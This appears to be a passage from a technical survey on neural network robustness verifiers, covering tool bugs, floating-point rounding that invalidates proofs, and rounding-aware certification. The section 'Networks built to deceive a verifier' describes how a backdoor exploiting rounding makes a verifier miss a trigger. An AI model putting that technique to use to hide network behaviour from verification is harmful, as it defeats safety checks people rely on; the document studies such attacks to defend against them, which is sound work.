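On the last three types, only the tools with bugs verified any inputs. Many of these inputs may well be robust, since attacks found no counterexamples, but the faulty tools' proofs don't establish this. A reader who saw only the verified shares would conclude that the faulty tools were the best by a wide margin.

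All the false proofs came from five networks with average pooling, tanh or transformer layers. On the 16 networks with only ReLUs and convolutional or fully connected layers, no tool made a mistake on any of the 137 planted instances. That is somewhat reassuring, because much of the evidence on verifiers comes from networks of this kind.

The test can miss large bugs, though. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input ball and the ranges of the hidden neurons. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only after they had shrunk these by between 26% and 50%. With less shrinkage, the bounds were still too loose to verify the instance, so the test missed the bug. A tool that checked only 80% of the intended radius could therefore pass on these networks while reporting certified bounds at least 25% too large, whereas DualApp's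 median gain over its best competitor was about 2%.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample. This version can catch accidental bugs, but because it has no ordinary inputs, a developer could pass it by never returning "verified". ACT, one of the 2026 entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses a less demanding check. It runs sampled inputs through the network and checks whether the results lie within its computed bounds. A single value outside them reveals a bug, even if the network has no counterexample, so such a check might well have caught the pooling error.

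### When rounding breaks a proof

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network that people run. Most proofs treat the network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which equals 0 in the common 64-bit format because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. In the order 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020, the answer is 2020. Software libraries and graphics cards add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

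Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether errors of this kind can invalidate a proof. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and 32 verified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then looked for the point in its perturbation ball where the margin was smallest. From there, they made tiny random changes until rounding changed the network's answer.

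Tests on five implementations of the same convolution found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, with 16 of 160 for MNIST and 66 of 160 for CIFAR-10. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard had moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the figure of one quarter, though high, isn't an error rate for ordinary test images. The incomplete verifier CROWN was much less exposed to rounding error. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds failed before the true margin got so small. Looser bounds lower a tool's score on both measures, but they also give it some protection against rounding.

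A single query at a fixed ε will rarely land this close to the boundary. A binary search with a complete verifier converges on the boundary, so a finely computed certified lower bound is more vulnerable to numerical error than a verified robustness ratio. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 as a precaution gives no guarantee, because the error could be much larger on networks with unusual weights.

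### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori and colleagues showed how large the error can become when an attacker designs the network. They started with an MNIST classifier on which MIPVerify had found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images at ε = 0.1. They added a backdoor that changes the network's answer when one corner pixel is slightly brighter than usual. The backdoor depends on a sum of very large numbers that cancel, and because of rounding, the verifier wrongly concludes that the backdoor can never turn on.

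MIPVerify again reported 4.38%, but the correct figure was 100% because the trigger lies within the ball around every image. No difference in the literature between two tools built in good faith is nearly as large as this error.

Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by changing every weight by a tiny random amount, such as one part in a billion. The original classifier gave the same verification result on every test image after such a change. The backdoor depends on exact cancellation, so the change has about a 50% chance of disabling it permanently. In a test where the backdoor survived, the verifier then detected it on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible and don't present their defence as a general solution. Later work by some of the same researchers uses the execution environment as the trigger, so the network misbehaves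 only with a particular order of addition or numerical precision.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a method that computes one constant L for each pair of classes. L limits how fast the margin can change anywhere, and the method certifies an input if its margin is larger than L × ε. Because L is a worst case over all inputs, the method has a good deal of slack, which one might hope would absorb rounding errors. The certifier tested, by Tobler and colleagues, calculates in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

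Murray still found false certificates on all three image classifiers tested, in the 32-bit format the classifiers use. These occurred at ε values between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the ℓ2 norm. Tables that print averages to four decimal places would not show errors of that size. At the usual ε values, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these classifiers.

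Murray then added a very large constant to the neurons in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This barely changes the network in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies rounding errors about a million times in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. The search also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. It may have missed other false certificates.

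Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the margin, both at the input itself (E₁) and anywhere else in the ball (E₂). The new certifier approves an input only if

margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every rival class. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Before a network goes into use, its developer can also run it in 64-bit precision and measure some of the error, which allows smaller values of E₁ and E₂.

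The table shows verified accuracy for this certifier, with those measurements, and for DeepPoly. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version.

| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
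| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly leads Murray's method by about five percentage points if the network computes exactly, but trails it by more than 24 once the proof has to cover rounding. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its calculation, and these allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds its allowance to the margin at the end.

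The lost certificates mostly reflect what each tool can prove. The networks' true robustness probably changes very little, so the result doesn't mean that rounding creates counterexamples for 38% of CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is also slightly uneven. It favors DeepPoly in that DeepPoly had to cover a smaller set of changes and Murray left out part of DeepPoly's rounding error, but the training method was designed for Lipschitz-based certification, which helps Murray's certifier.

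### What soundness costs

Rounding reduces verified accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Without the 64-bit measurements, Murray's certifier loses 19 percentage points of verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less than one on EMNIST-ByClass, although the two networks have the same architecture. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the ε in the test.

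Arithmetic precision matters even more. Neither tool certifies anything in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic neither loses any certificates to rounding, so a user who can run the network in 64-bit gets soundness without a lower score.

Murray's certifier takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after at most a few minutes of preparation per network. Preparation takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, but took tens of hours when done in exact fractions. The software is a possible weak point because the certifier is an ordinary Python program without a formal proof, although the proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory.

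For complete verifiers, Jia and Rinard consider exact solvers, which would probably be too slow, and solvers that always round in the safe direction, which seem more practical. Restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid also removes the problem, because the network's output can then be rounded back to the correct value on every machine, but this requires a different kind of network.

Proof-producing verifiers deal with bugs by returning evidence that a separate program can check. When a mixed-integer or branch-and-bound tool rules out a case, it has shown that a set of linear constraints contradict each other. The evidence can be a list of multipliers, one for each constraint, chosen so that the multiplied constraints add up to something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1. A small program can check this in exact arithmetic, using only multiplication and addition. A bug in the search can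 then waste time or produce a proof that fails the check, but it can't produce a false "verified" result.

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022 and reported little extra running time on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Those networks have only a few hundred neurons, and a proof needs evidence for every case, so the added time could be different on large image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the technique is tied to a particular verifier and can't test other tools. A checked proof about real numbers doesn't cover the rounding in the deployed network. A user who wants protection against both kinds of error needs a proof whose constraints include the rounding.
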